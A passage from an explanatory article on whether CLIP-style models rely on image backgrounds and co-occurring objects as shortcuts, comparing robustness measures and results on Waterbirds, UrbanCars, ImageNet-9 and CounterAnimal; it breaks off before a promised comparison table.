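# Background and Co-occurrence Shortcuts in CLIP-Style Models: Do Larger or Curated Datasets Remove Them?

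## How CLIP classifies images and how background reliance is measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training neural networks to connect images with text. The name also refers to the models that OpenAI first trained with it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with a dataset of 400 million captioned images from the internet. A CLIP model can sort photographs into categories it was never trained to label, because a user only has to write the categories as text. Many other groups have since trained CLIP-style models of other sizes and on other data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) evaluated 194 publicly available ones, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training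 adjusts).

Like other image classifiers, CLIP-style models can reach a correct answer from the wrong evidence. Photographs of polar bears usually contain snow, so a model can do well on polar bears by recognising snow, then fail on a bear standing on grass. Researchers call a cue a shortcut, or spurious correlation, when it is associated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. As a practical example, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) cites models for diagnosing COVID that became much less accurate when cues such as hospital tags were missing from the images. Researchers disagree about whether the larger and more varied data behind CLIP-style models removes shortcuts, partly because of how these models classify images and partly because of how researchers score them.

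### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP-style model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and a text encoder, which does the same for a caption. Radford and colleagues built the image encoder either as a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or as a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. ViT-B/32 is a "base" size Vision Transformer with patches 32 pixels wide, and ViT-L/14 is a "large" one with patches 14 pixels wide. ViT-B/32 splits a 224 × 224 pixel image into 49 patches, while ViT-L/14 splits it into 256. The model then maps the outputs of both encoders into one shared space and rescales every vector to length one. The similarity of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

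During training the model receives a batch of N image-caption pairs; Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768. It computes the similarity of every image with every caption, about 1.07 billion values per batch, of which only N belong to true pairs. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatches, by reducing this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

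Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j. The temperature $\tau$ is a single number, also learned in training, that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to image i's own caption among all N captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to caption i's own image among all N images. The loss averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Random guessing would give each true match a probability of 1 in 32,768 and a loss of about 10.4, while matching every pair correctly with certainty would give a loss of 0.

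Matching images to captions is easier than writing captions. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each caption exactly. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words the caption contained. Switching the simpler network to the matching task made it another four times more efficient. A matching model needs only enough information about an image to tell its caption apart from the others in the batch. The bear supplies some of that information and the snow may too, and the formula has no term that separates them.

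### The training sets

OpenAI assembled its 400 million pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, taking at most 20,000 pairs per query to roughly balance the subjects. It never released the set, so Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built a public one of the same size, described in *LAION-400M*. The LAION family has since grown to 5.85 billion pairs, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The sets that matter most for comparing background reliance appear below, with rounded sizes from Sarridis and colleagues.

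| Training set | Image-caption pairs | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's set | 400 million | Web search with a quota per query; unreleased |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | Public web crawl, loosely filtered |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | Public web crawl, loosely filtered |
| DataComp-1B | 1 billion | Filtered subset of a larger web pool |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | Web pairs that a trained filtering network selected |
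| DFN-5B | 5 billion | Web pairs that a trained filtering network selected |
| WebLI-10B | 10 billion | Google's web crawl in 109 languages |

Curated and uncurated datasets differ in how much selection they have undergone. Sarridis and colleagues describe OpenAI's set as curated and the LAION sets as loosely filtered, but Schuhmann and colleagues had already used a CLIP model to discard LAION pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. Even a "raw" web set has usually been cleaned, for example by removing duplicates, tiny images and very short captions.

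### Zero-shot classification

After training, CLIP can classify photographs without learning anything further. A user writes a prompt for each possible category, such as "a photo of a flamingo". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the photograph. The model then chooses the category whose prompt vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has had no labelled examples of the task. Mathematically, it is a linear classifier, like the final layer of an ordinary image classifier, except that the text encoder produces the weights from the prompts.

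The wording of the prompts and the list of categories are part of the classifier. Radford and colleagues found that a bare class name can be ambiguous, since "crane" in ImageNet can mean the bird or the machine. The template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Their best model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

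Because a zero-shot model never trains on the task's dataset, it cannot pick up that dataset's peculiarities as a conventional classifier can. However, Radford and colleagues caution in a footnote that it can still exploit a spurious correlation shared by the web data and the test data. Snow behind polar bears is a plausible example, since photographs of polar bears often include snow, whatever their source.

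### Background and co-occurrence shortcuts

A model uses a background shortcut when it treats an object's surroundings as evidence of the object's class. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) measured one on photographs of polar bears (labelled "ice bear" in ImageNet) from the wildlife observation site iNaturalist. A ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION-400M recognised 97.62% of the bears on snow and 70.91% of the bears on grass. The photographs come from their CounterAnimal dataset, which has two groups for each animal. The easy group shows the animal on the background where this reference model did best, and the hard group shows it on the background where the model did worst.

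A model takes a co-occurrence shortcut when it identifies an object by something else that often appears with it. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this shortcut together with reliance on the background. Each image shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a second object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training images, 95% of country cars have a country background, such as a forest road, and 95% have a country object beside them, such as a cow. Urban cars appear with urban backgrounds, such as alleys, and urban objects, such as fireplugs, at the same rates. The two cues are independent within each class, so 90.25% of the cars have both usual companions (0.95 × 0.95) and 0.25% have neither. A model that relies on the cow to recognise a truck will do well on most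 of these images but badly on a truck beside a fireplug.

Two kinds of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of co-occurring object give eight groups. Each group contains all the images that share a class (the kind of car) and a context (the background and object). Nearly every measure of shortcut reliance starts by dividing images into groups like these.

### How Waterbirds works

The best-known dataset of this type is older than CLIP. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, whose photographs come with a species name and a mask that marks the pixels of the bird. They labelled a bird a waterbird if it was a seabird, such as an albatross, gull or puffin, or a waterfowl, such as a mallard or grebe, and a landbird otherwise. With the mask they cut out each bird and pasted it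 onto a scene from Places, a collection of landscape and scene photographs. Water scenes were oceans or natural lakes, and land scenes were bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which gives four very unequal groups:

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
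| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Roder and Schweighofer (2026) list all four group counts in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. The counts add up to 4,795 training images, and the smallest group has 56 images of waterbirds on land. Both figures match those that Sagawa and colleagues report.

In the test set, by contrast, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few birds on mismatched backgrounds to measure accuracy on them. They compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set, so a model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only about 1.2 points. Roder and Schweighofer use the plain average over the test images, so average accuracies from different papers are not always comparable.

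Waterbirds became the standard test because the experimenter controls the background. Sagawa and colleagues chose it, knew which pixels belonged to it and could produce as many images of a rare combination as they needed, which they could not do for their other datasets. Their results on Waterbirds also included a failure that average accuracy did not show, since a ResNet-50 they fine-tuned in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Li and colleagues called Waterbirds the most widely used dataset for work on shortcuts, but objected that it tests only one shortcut and real photographs contain several. Wang and Lu (2026) still chose it for *Inference Dynamics*, along with UrbanCars, because the shortcuts in both are easy to locate in the image and to control.

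A zero-shot CLIP-style model never trains on the 4,795 images, so the 95-to-5 split doesn't affect it. If it does worse on waterbirds in a forest than on waterbirds at sea, it learned that weakness from the web data, or the pasted images are difficult for some other reason.

### Measures of reliance

Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of $acc_g$ over all groups, where $acc_g$ is the share of images in group g that the model classifies correctly. A high value requires the model to do well on every group, but background reliance is not the only possible cause of a low one. For example, a model that answered "landbird" to every picture would score 0 on both waterbird groups, whatever the background.

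On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues found worst-group accuracy too coarse because it mostly reflects images where both the background and the companion object are unusual. They added gaps, which measure how much accuracy a model loses when only the background is unusual, when only the companion object is unusual, or when both are. Each loss is relative to the model's average accuracy on images with the training proportions.

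CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups allow a simpler comparison. The drop is accuracy on the easy group minus accuracy on the hard group, in percentage points. The error ratio is the error rate on the hard group divided by the error rate on the easy group. The following table uses invented figures, with the same number of photographs in each group.

| Invented example | Smaller model | Larger model |
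|---|---|---|
| Polar bears on snow (easy) | 84% | 92% |
| Polar bears on grass (hard) | 56% | 78% |
| Flamingos on water (easy) | 76% | 88% |
| Flamingos against the sky (hard) | 64% | 82% |
| Average of the easy groups | 80% | 90% |
| Average of the hard groups | 60% | 80% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 56% | 78% |
| **Drop** | 80 − 60 = 20 points | 90 − 80 = 10 points |
| **Error ratio** | 40 / 20 = 2 | 20 / 10 = 2 |

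The larger model makes exactly half as many mistakes in every group, so its worst-group accuracy is 22 points higher and its drop is half as large. The error ratio is unchanged because an unusual background still doubles the chance of a mistake. The drop measures how many more animals the model will miss on unusual backgrounds, while the error ratio is more useful for judging whether the model has become less sensitive to the background, rather than better at recognising animals in general.

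The two measures can also disagree on real data. In Wang and colleagues' results for the reference model, accuracy drops by 26.71 points for polar bears and by 45.92 points for vultures, which the model recognises better against the sky than in a tree. But polar bears have the higher error ratio. Their error rate is about 12 times as high on grass as in snow, where it is only 2.38%, while the rate for vultures rises less than fivefold, from 12.24% to 58.16%. The error ratio becomes unstable when the easy group is nearly perfect, because a handful of photographs can then change it a great deal, so it is best read alongside the drop.

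Effective robustness deals with the same difficulty by asking what a model's general accuracy would lead one to expect. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from a pair of hypothetical models. One scores 80% on an ordinary test set and 75% on a shifted one, where the photographs differ in some systematic way. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets but loses 14 points instead of 5. To separate accuracy from robustness, the authors plotted 78 standard ImageNet models and found that accuracy on the ordinary test set predicts accuracy on the shifted set closely, along a line. They define effective robustness as the distance from that line:

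$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

Here $acc_1$ is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary set, $acc_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta$ is the shifted-set accuracy that the line predicts. A model on the line has an effective robustness $\rho$ of zero. A method could raise $\rho$ while making the model worse on both sets, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much the method improves the model's accuracy on the shifted set.

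They fit the line on a logit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. On that scale, we should expect a smaller drop at higher accuracy. If the line has a slope of one and passes through the smaller model in the invented table, an easy accuracy of 90% predicts a hard accuracy of about 77.1%. The larger model reaches 80%, so its effective robustness is about 2.9 points, although its hard accuracy is 20 points higher than the smaller model's.

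On CounterAnimal, the easy group serves as the ordinary test set and the hard group as the shifted one. Wang and colleagues fitted separate lines to CLIP models and to models trained on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness there depends on which line is the baseline, and a CLIP model above the line for other CLIP models may still be below the line for ImageNet models.

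## The view that broad web data weakens background shortcuts

A background helps a classifier only if it appears more often with one class than with the others. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds are over water, so a water background multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 19. Suppose a web collection showed 60% of waterbirds and 30% of landbirds over water. Water would then only double the odds, and a model would gain more from the bird's own features.

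On this view, broad web data weakens background shortcuts because it shows each class in varied settings. The web has polar bears on snow, but also in zoos, cartoons and museum cases. The more settings a dataset covers for each class, the less useful any one setting is for predicting the class. A larger sample from the same source would not help, because classes and backgrounds would still appear together in the same proportions.

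Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, attribute CLIP's robustness to its more diverse training images. In their account, captions help indirectly, by making it easier to collect varied images. A conventional dataset needs consistent class labels for every image, which makes a varied collection hard to assemble, whereas a CLIP-style model learns from whatever text came with a picture.

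Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, had already shown with conventional classifiers that varied backgrounds can have this effect. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and insect, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. They then pasted each object onto a background from a randomly chosen class, so that the background no longer predicted the answer. A model trained on these composites scored about 15% on pictures that contained only a background, where guessing would score 11%. Models trained on the ordinary photographs scored between 41.5% and 45.7%. On objects with random backgrounds, the accuracy of the model trained on composites was 17.3% higher than that of a model trained on unedited images, although it did worse on the unedited images. Web photographs do not have randomised backgrounds, so it is an open question how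 closely web data approximates this condition.

### CLIP on the ImageNet variants

Results released with CLIP in 2021 made people optimistic. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, compared a large Vision Transformer trained with CLIP to a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's labels. The test sets were ImageNet and five others that cover ImageNet classes but collect or depict them differently.

| Test set | Images | ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-L | Difference |
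|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The ordinary test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's collection process | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions of 200 classes | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | Objects on random backgrounds, rotated and from varied viewpoints | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black and white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
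| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Because the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, the last column approximates CLIP's effective robustness, provided that the ResNet-101 lies near the line for ImageNet models. OpenAI reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap". The improvement on ImageNetV2 is the smallest in the table, but Fang and colleagues considered it remarkable because years of research on new training methods had not improved robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

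Results like these suggested that web-scale training had largely solved the problem of test images that differ from the training images, a view that Wang and colleagues later described and disputed. The results also drew attention to the training data, because Radford and colleagues had found that the architecture and size of their CLIP models did not affect effective robustness, so neither could easily explain the difference from ImageNet models. Sarridis and colleagues' recent comparison of 194 models tests how far this optimism applies to shortcuts.

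None of the five test sets isolates the background. ObjectNet comes closest, but it also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, so its 39.7-point gap cannot be attributed to the background alone. The ImageNet-A figure also exaggerates the contrast, because the photographs in that set were chosen because a shallower version of the ResNet-101 misclassified them.

### Which part of CLIP's training made it robust

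CLIP differs from a conventional ImageNet model in several ways. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of language during training, prompting at test time, and the contrastive (matching) loss.

They dismissed the number of images as an explanation for robustness on the basis of earlier work. Taori and colleagues, among others, had trained models on random fractions of a dataset and found that smaller samples lowered accuracy on the ordinary and shifted test sets together, so the models stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies.

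To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and natural captions. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. The text included the class name for 94% of them. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on this dataset, ImageNet-Captions, and trained the same encoder as an ordinary classifier on the labels of the same images. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, which suggests that training on captions did not make the CLIP model more robust. Neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models.

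A text encoder trained on OpenAI's much larger dataset might have learned something that one trained on 463,622 captions could not. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with OpenAI's trained text encoder in place of a new one. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the robustness with almost no language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP models do gain robustness. They started with a model trained on the images alone through SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and trained a classifier on the 1.69 million images whose text named exactly one class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model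 trained on all the images and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, although the classifier used no language model and only 11.4% of the text labels.

Prompts didn't explain the robustness either. Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred experiments with different templates and class names, including some templates made of random words. Some wordings raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, and mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. As for the loss, three other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness. Wang and colleagues later argued from theory that the CLIP objective adds none.

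Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounted for nearly all of the effect. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports consistent results for more models. Zero-shot models trained on OpenAI's set, YFCC-15M, LAION-400M, LAION-2B, DataComp or Conceptual 12M (12 million captioned web images) were all robust to the ImageNet shifts, while models trained on ImageNet-Captions were not. The robustness of the models trained on only 12 million pairs is further evidence against dataset size as the explanation.

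The role of captions is less settled. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) cites evidence that caption-trained models do better than SimCLR models when the dataset is large and the captions are descriptive and consistent. But that evidence comes from transfer learning, where a model is trained further on a new task, while Fang and colleagues studied robustness without further training.

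Fang and colleagues showed that the choice between training datasets such as ImageNet and YFCC-15M matters, but they did not establish that the number of settings per object is the reason. The datasets differ in many ways, including subject matter, photographic style and how people chose the images, and the study did not vary the number of settings while holding everything else fixed. Their models were also much weaker than OpenAI's. The best CLIP model trained on the Flickr text of ImageNet-Captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, and the CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M scored half as much as OpenAI's best.

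### Results on swapped backgrounds

ImageNet-9 gives more direct evidence about backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested OpenAI's CLIP models on the version with random backgrounds. The model with a ViT-L/14 image encoder scored 91.9%, and the one with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 81.1%.

Supervised ResNet-50s are a fair comparison for the smaller CLIP model because the image encoders are about the same size. Xiao and colleagues measured 76.3% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training. Rubinstein and colleagues list results from 63.7% to 81.1% for six other ways of training a ResNet-50, several of them designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. The smaller CLIP model, used zero-shot, equals the best of these and beats the ordinary ResNet-50 by 4.8 points. The supervised results come from other papers, so small differences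 in procedure could account for part of that gap. The list has no supervised model comparable to ViT-L/14, so that model's higher figure of 91.9% reflects web data and a much larger network together.

A high score on random backgrounds also does not measure how much the model uses the background. Xiao and colleagues measured this by comparing accuracy on random backgrounds with accuracy on backgrounds from other images of the same class. Their ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 82.3% on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% on random ones, a gap of 6.0 points. Rubinstein and colleagues used only random backgrounds. Since no model can exceed 100% on same-class backgrounds, the gap for ViT-L/14 is at most 8.1 points, but it could still be larger than the supervised ResNet-50's 6.0. Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate models tend to have smaller gaps, so some of CLIP's advantage could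 come from its general accuracy.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to divide each image into objects, then cropped each object onto plain grey before CLIP classified it. Accuracy rose from 91.9% to 95.2% for ViT-L/14 and from 81.1% to 85.6% for the CLIP ResNet-50. By that measure, the background could explain about 40% of the larger model's errors. However, they used the correct label to choose which crop to classify, so the improvement is larger than a real system could achieve. When they chose the crop without the label, ViT-L/14's accuracy fell to 88.6%, below its score on the untouched images.

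They also tested the models on UrbanCars, where an object beside the car acts as a second shortcut. The five supervised ResNet-50 methods had worst-group accuracies from 34.0% to 90.8%, and zero-shot ViT-L/14 beat four of them with 87.2%. The supervised models were at a disadvantage because they were trained on UrbanCars' own skewed images, so the ViT-L/14 result is good evidence that cars are less tightly linked to their surroundings in CLIP's web data than in those images. But the CLIP ResNet-50 reached only 64.8%, which shows that a model trained on the same web data can still do badly when the usual surroundings are missing.

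A model can do well on ImageNet-9 and still do poorly on other background tests. On the background portion of ImageNet-D, which also has misleading backgrounds, ViT-L/14 scored 17.6%. Cropping the images to the objects, again with help from the correct label, raised this to 68.0%. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes, such as fish and vehicles, so a background can somewhat mislead a model that still chooses the correct class.

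### Whether the test images resemble the training images

Wang and colleagues raised two objections to the evidence from ImageNet variants. Researchers built these test sets to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models, and a CLIP model trained on other images may have different ones. The web data may also include the test images or very similar ones, in which case CLIP was recognising familiar pictures. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) gives some support to the concern that the gains are narrow. It found that CLIP was more robust than standard models on natural shifts, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but generally not on the benchmark's other kinds of test.

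Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, compared test images with training images, measuring similarity as the cosine between the vectors that a CLIP model assigned to them. They found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in the training data, and 35% of those without a close match.

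To find out how much of CLIP's performance depended on such images, they removed those images from the training data. They started with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates and very similar images, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. This left a training set no more similar to the test images than ImageNet is. They then trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch on each reduced dataset.

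| Images removed from the training set | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% | 43.99% |
| Those too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% | 44.12% |
| Those too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% | 45.08% |
| Those too close to ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 68.75% | 50.14% | 72.82% | 43.73% |
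| Those too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% | 44.39% |

CLIP's accuracy fell most on sketches, by 5.4 points (10.8% of the original accuracy), to 44.78% without the close matches. According to the line for ImageNet models, an ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score only about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP kept about 85% of its advantage. The objection about overlap is therefore correct, but overlap explains only a small part of the effect.

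The ObjectNet column matters more for backgrounds because ObjectNet deliberately changes them. Accuracy on it changed by less than half a point when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the LAION-400M images closest to ObjectNet, or those closest to any of the six test sets. They had few images to remove for ObjectNet, because LAION-400M and ImageNet are about equally similar to it. Similarity between training and test images is thus a poor explanation of CLIP's lead on ObjectNet.

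The same experiments suggest that many web pairs contribute little. Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected the 100 million LAION pairs most similar to the six test sets, and a model trained on them roughly matched one trained on LAION-200M. The remaining pairs could still be useful for other tasks, since the selection was based only on these test sets.

They limit what they claim from the retraining. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed the sketches closest to it but kept sketches of cats and furniture, so the model still learned about sketches in general. They argue that removing a whole style is impractical because nobody can say exactly where it ends. For example, a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug may or may not count as a sketch.

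The method also doesn't address Wang and colleagues' other objection. It deletes images that resemble a particular test image, regardless of how the object relates to its surroundings. If most polar bear photographs on the web show snow, most of those left after pruning will too. A test set designed around ImageNet's weaknesses may never reveal that a model relies on the snow, so Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal from a CLIP model's mistakes. On CounterAnimal, the ImageNet models were more robust than the CLIP models.

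## The view that CLIP learns the web's own habitat cues

The backgrounds that mislead a model depend on its training images. If nearly all the pelicans in one training set are on water, while another set also has many in flight, a model trained on the first set would have more trouble recognizing a pelican against the sky than a model trained on the second.

This is why Wang and colleagues object to testing CLIP on the ImageNet variants. They think a fair test has to target the correlations in web data such as LAION.

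On this view, CLIP learns associations common in web images, such as polar bears with snow, and a bigger crawl of the same web would only repeat them. Wang and colleagues support the view with a theorem about CLIP's training objective, but their main evidence is the CounterAnimal dataset.

### How Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues searched iNaturalist for animals in ImageNet's classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They then removed by hand any photographs that showed the wrong animal, had damaged pixels or contained more than one kind of object. They also removed those where the animal was mostly hidden or did not fill most of the frame. This cleaning rules out some ordinary reasons for a mistake, but it does not equalise the animals' poses or the camera angles.

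Wang and colleagues then labelled the background of each photograph as one of 14 types: ground, water, earth, sand, snow, grass, human, sky, road, rock, shrub, indoor, tree or outdoor. "Human" covers animals that somebody is holding. They acknowledge that the types overlap ("ground" and "earth", for example), and they left out photographs they found hard to label.

In the last step, the reference model (the ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M) classified every photograph zero-shot with the prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The finished dataset keeps the 45 animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points across backgrounds. Each animal's easy group contains the photographs on the background where the model was most accurate, and its hard group contains those on the background where it was least accurate. There are 7,174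 easy and 5,926 hard photographs, or about 159 and 132 per animal. Overall accuracy is the average over the 45 animals, so each animal counts equally regardless of how many photographs it has.

In the first version of the paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) called the groups "common" and "counter" and described them as animals in usual and unusual surroundings. "Easy" and "hard" are more accurate names because the grouping depended on the reference model's accuracy, not on how often each background occurs.

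Other researchers have since used the dataset to test for background bias. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside Waterbirds to compare methods for deleting a concept from a model's image vectors.

### Accuracy by animal

The reference model recognised 67.13% of the animals in the easy groups and 36.95% of those in the hard groups, a drop of 30.18 points. The table gives its results for seven of the 45 animals.

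| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water snake | Water | 68.87% | Ground | 1.23% | 67.65 |
| Black stork | Grass | 77.78% | Sky | 14.77% | 63.01 |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% | 45.92 |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Human | 17.02% | 39.90 |
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% | 26.71 |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.70% | Sky | 55.45% | 24.25 |
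| King snake | Earth | 32.46% | Grass | 22.45% | 10.01 |

Even the smallest drop among the 45 animals, the king snake's, is twice the 5-point threshold. Polar bears, the paper's main example, have a smaller drop than the average animal.

Not all of these gaps have the same likely cause. The name "water snake" includes the easy background, so any snake in water fits the prompt, and the model almost never chose that name for a snake on dry ground. Photos of a dung beetle in someone's palm are usually taken from closer than photos of one on soil, and the beetle's pose and lighting differ too, so the background is not the only change. The model recognised only 18.18% of minks on grass, their easy background, and none in water, so it was poor at recognising minks on either background. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that CounterAnimal's gaps cannot come from background reliance alone, and Agarwal,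 Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute most CLIP errors on the dataset to confusion between similar animals.

Wang and colleagues tested 27 CLIP models besides the reference model, and every one did worse on the hard groups, by 6.56 to 24.20 points. Larger models and models trained on filtered data generally had smaller drops.

The results for individual animals are also fairly consistent across models. A ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B was less accurate on the hard background for all 45 animals. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 was less accurate for 43 of them and slightly more accurate for king snakes and hyenas. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, the same data as the reference model, recognised 85.00% of beavers on grass and 75.73% in water, the reverse of the reference model's pattern. Wang and colleagues interpret such reversals as a sign that their selection had overfitted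 to the reference model for those animals.

### Comparison with models trained on ImageNet

The paper makes the surprising claim that ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet are more robust than CLIP models on these photographs. The first version made this claim in its abstract. The published version states that the correlations in CounterAnimal "have limited influence for ImageNet models". The next table pairs ImageNet models with OpenAI's CLIP models of the same type. The accuracies and drops are from Wang and colleagues, and the error ratios are calculated from them.

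| Image encoder | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.37 | 1.83 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 64.02% | 40.70% | 23.32 | 1.65 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.76% | 68.18% | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 64.27% | 45.15% | 19.12 | 1.54 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.84% | 64.36% | 15.48 | 1.77 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 | 1.76 |
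| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 | 1.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 | 1.61 |

In every pair, the ImageNet model's accuracy drops 5.5 to 8 points less than the CLIP model's, but its error ratio is never lower. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 misclassifies 15.03% of the easy photographs and 25.02% of the hard ones, so the hard background multiplies its errors by 1.66. The CLIP ViT-B/16 goes from 26.92% to 43.44%, a factor of 1.61. The ImageNet model loses fewer points because it makes fewer mistakes with these animals to begin with.

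ImageNet models are therefore more robust when measured by the drop, but the two kinds of training are about equal when measured by the error ratio. Drops of 10 to 15 points also do not fit the description "limited influence" well.

Small differences in the error ratio are not worth ranking, because the ratio depends on the prompts and the averaging method. When Wang and colleagues averaged OpenAI's 80 prompt templates instead of using one, the CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 76.58% and 60.58%, which raises its ratio to 1.68, just above the ImageNet model's. If every photograph counts equally, rather than every animal, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 drops 15.35 points with an error ratio of 2.18, and the CLIP ViT-B/16 drops 20.01 points with a ratio of 1.77.

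A third way to compare the models is effective robustness. Wang and colleagues fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model and concluded that ImageNet models get more hard photographs right than CLIP models with similar accuracy on the easy ones. The results for individual models are more mixed. The following table matches three ImageNet models with the OpenAI and LAION models closest to them in easy accuracy. Each cell gives easy accuracy, then hard accuracy.

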